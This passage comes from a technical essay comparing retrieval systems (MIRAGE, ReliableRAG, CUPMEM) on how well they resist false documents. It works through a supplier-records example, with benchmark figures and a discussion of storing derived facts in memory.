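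It's also unclear what the blocking step detects. Removing the two-website requirement lowered the score on all-false passages by 26.5%, while removing the limit on contradictions lowered it by only 4.9%. Edited copies should come from the same websites as the originals, but the prompt for writing them forbids web addresses, so some may have lost the address that identifies their source. If so, the system was partly detecting the editing rather than the falsehood.

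### Why agreement doesn't help an unstated truth

In the supplier task, MIRAGE would have nothing to count in favour of "Brindle". No document states this answer, so it can't receive a score. Most of the records that imply it would have no supporters either, since a certificate entry and an arrival time concern different facts.

The system would probably also miss the contradiction with the review. Suppose the log has the line "V-18, due 10:00, received 10:40" (an invented example). It shares almost no words with the sentence praising Orison, so the system would skip the pair. Comparing them anyway wouldn't help, because only the vendor directory links V-18 to Orison. A reader has to combine the log, the review and the directory to see the contradiction, so a method that compares two sentences at a time can't find it.

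When there are no contradictions, the ranking depends on trust and relevance. As the top search result on a commercial site, the review would score 0.55 (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1). An internal log with no web address gets a trust value of 0.4, so with half the review's relevance it would score 0.35. If a second trade site repeated the claim about Orison, the review's score would rise to 1.24. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their system may rate misinformation as trustworthy when several sources repeat it.

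The language model would then receive both the review and the log, along with an instruction to prefer higher-scoring claims and add no unverified facts. Read strictly, that instruction could make the model less likely to derive "Brindle", because no verified claim states it.

MIRAGE might do better when one record refutes the falsehood by name. In the branch task, a search for counter-evidence on Brookmere could return the record of its battery maintenance, and comparing two sentences might be enough to reveal the conflict.

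### Building an answer from small facts

ReliableRAG is closer to what the supplier task needs, because it links facts from several documents. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, describe a process with four steps:

1. A language model splits each document into triples, which are small facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "V-73; is the code of; Brindle Components".
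2. Another model call rates each triple's credibility from 0 to 10. It considers whether the subject and object are real, and then whether the stated relation between them holds.
3. The system ranks the triples by a weighted sum of relevance to the question (40%) and credibility (60%).
4. A model picks a triple from the top of the ranking and adds it to a chain. The system then searches again with the question and the chain so far, until the model decides that the chain is sufficient or the chain reaches a maximum length.

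The system keeps several chains at a time and passes the best ones to the model that writes the answer. An agent that has just linked V-73 to Brindle could therefore search for V-73 next, which would connect the directory to the other records.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions that take two to four steps to answer, adding one false document per question. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama3-8B, a small and now dated model, answered exactly right. A language model rated the credibility of the documents or triples, and the last row gives the better of ReliableRAG's two versions.

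| Condition | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary retrieval, one false document | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Low-credibility documents removed | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |

Simply removing low-rated documents recovered most of the lost accuracy, and ReliableRAG added another 1.7 to 6.5 points. On two of the three sets, it also beat ordinary retrieval run without any false documents, so part of its gain probably comes from better multi-step reasoning rather than resistance to falsehood. Its scores were much higher in a setting the paper calls ideal (53.4, 45.4 and 29.1), which suggests the method depends heavily on accurate credibility ratings.

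Those ratings are the weak point for the supplier task. The evaluator can reject a triple in which Albert Einstein received the first Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921, because it has learned the correct facts, but it has no such knowledge about Orison's deliveries. If it rates all the supplier triples about equally, the ranking depends on relevance alone, and the triple about Orison ranks first because it matches the question most closely.

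The way chains are scored adds to the problem. A chain's confidence is the product of the probabilities of the choices that built it, so every extra step lowers it. If the model gives each choice a probability of 0.9, a chain that takes the Orison claim and stops has a confidence of 0.81, while one that takes eight records and stops has a confidence of 0.39. The system would tend to keep the short chain even if every step in the long one were correct. Jiang and colleagues also found no gain from allowing more than four triples in a chain, although four are enough only to refute Orison, not to identify Brindle.

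A system that used the stated claim as a list of things to check would suit this task better than either design. It could generate three questions from the review: what is Orison's vendor code, when does its certificate expire, and when did its shipments arrive? Two records might then be enough to reject the claim, however relevant or widely repeated it was. MIRAGE partly does this by searching for counter-evidence, but it would need to carry the vendor code from one search to the next.

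### Working out the truth before anyone asks

All these designs take effect when a question arrives. A system can instead derive facts when it stores its documents, so that a later search finds those facts already stated. Chao and colleagues take this approach in CUPMEM, a prototype memory system they built alongside their benchmark.

They treat a user's situation as a set of attributes, such as health, location and daily routine, each with a current value. A new remark can change one value and make another wrong. CUPMEM keeps a structured account of the user's current state and, when a remark arrives, searches for older entries that the change may affect. In the cycling example, the remark about a broken leg would update the user's health, and the system should then find the entry about cycling to work and mark it as no longer valid. When the user later asks for a commuting plan, the system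 doesn't have to infer the connection between the broken leg and cycling.

The system could do something similar with the supplier records. It could keep an entry for each supplier and month, updated as logs arrive, with the supplier's name, the state of its certificate, the number of deliveries and the number that were late. Answering the question about March would then require three short entries instead of a search through codes, shipments and timestamps. The system could also use these entries to answer many other questions, whereas storing only final answers would require guessing which combinations of conditions people will ask about.

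The derivation could be accurate, because the system can load complete tables without relying on search results. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the 100 tasks when it had all the records and no false document. But the review would still be in the collection. In the direct-true condition, GPT-5.4 followed the falsehood on 35.8% of tasks even though a report stated the truth, so the error rate might be similar with a stored entry. The entry could work better than the report if it listed the records behind it, or if the system compared the review with the entry when the review arrived and marked the review as contradicted. *DRNoise* and Chao and colleagues each test only part of this arrangement.

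Storing a wrong conclusion would be worse than giving a single wrong answer, because the stored error can affect the answer to every later question on the subject. If each step of an eight-step derivation is right 99.5% of the time, about 4% of the stored entries will be wrong. Each wrong entry is an easily retrieved stated falsehood in the system's own collection, and the agent may trust it more than a trade review.

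Some inferences, such as the one from a bark scorpion to a move out of Portland, are too weak to store as facts, because a system that acted on a wrong one would delete a true entry. Derived entries can also go out of date. If the warehouse later corrects an arrival time, the number of late deliveries changes, and the system has to identify the entries that depended on the old figure. It can handle both problems by keeping the original records and storing a list of sources with each derived entry. A correction would trigger a new calculation, and an agent checking an entry could open the records behind it without searching for them.
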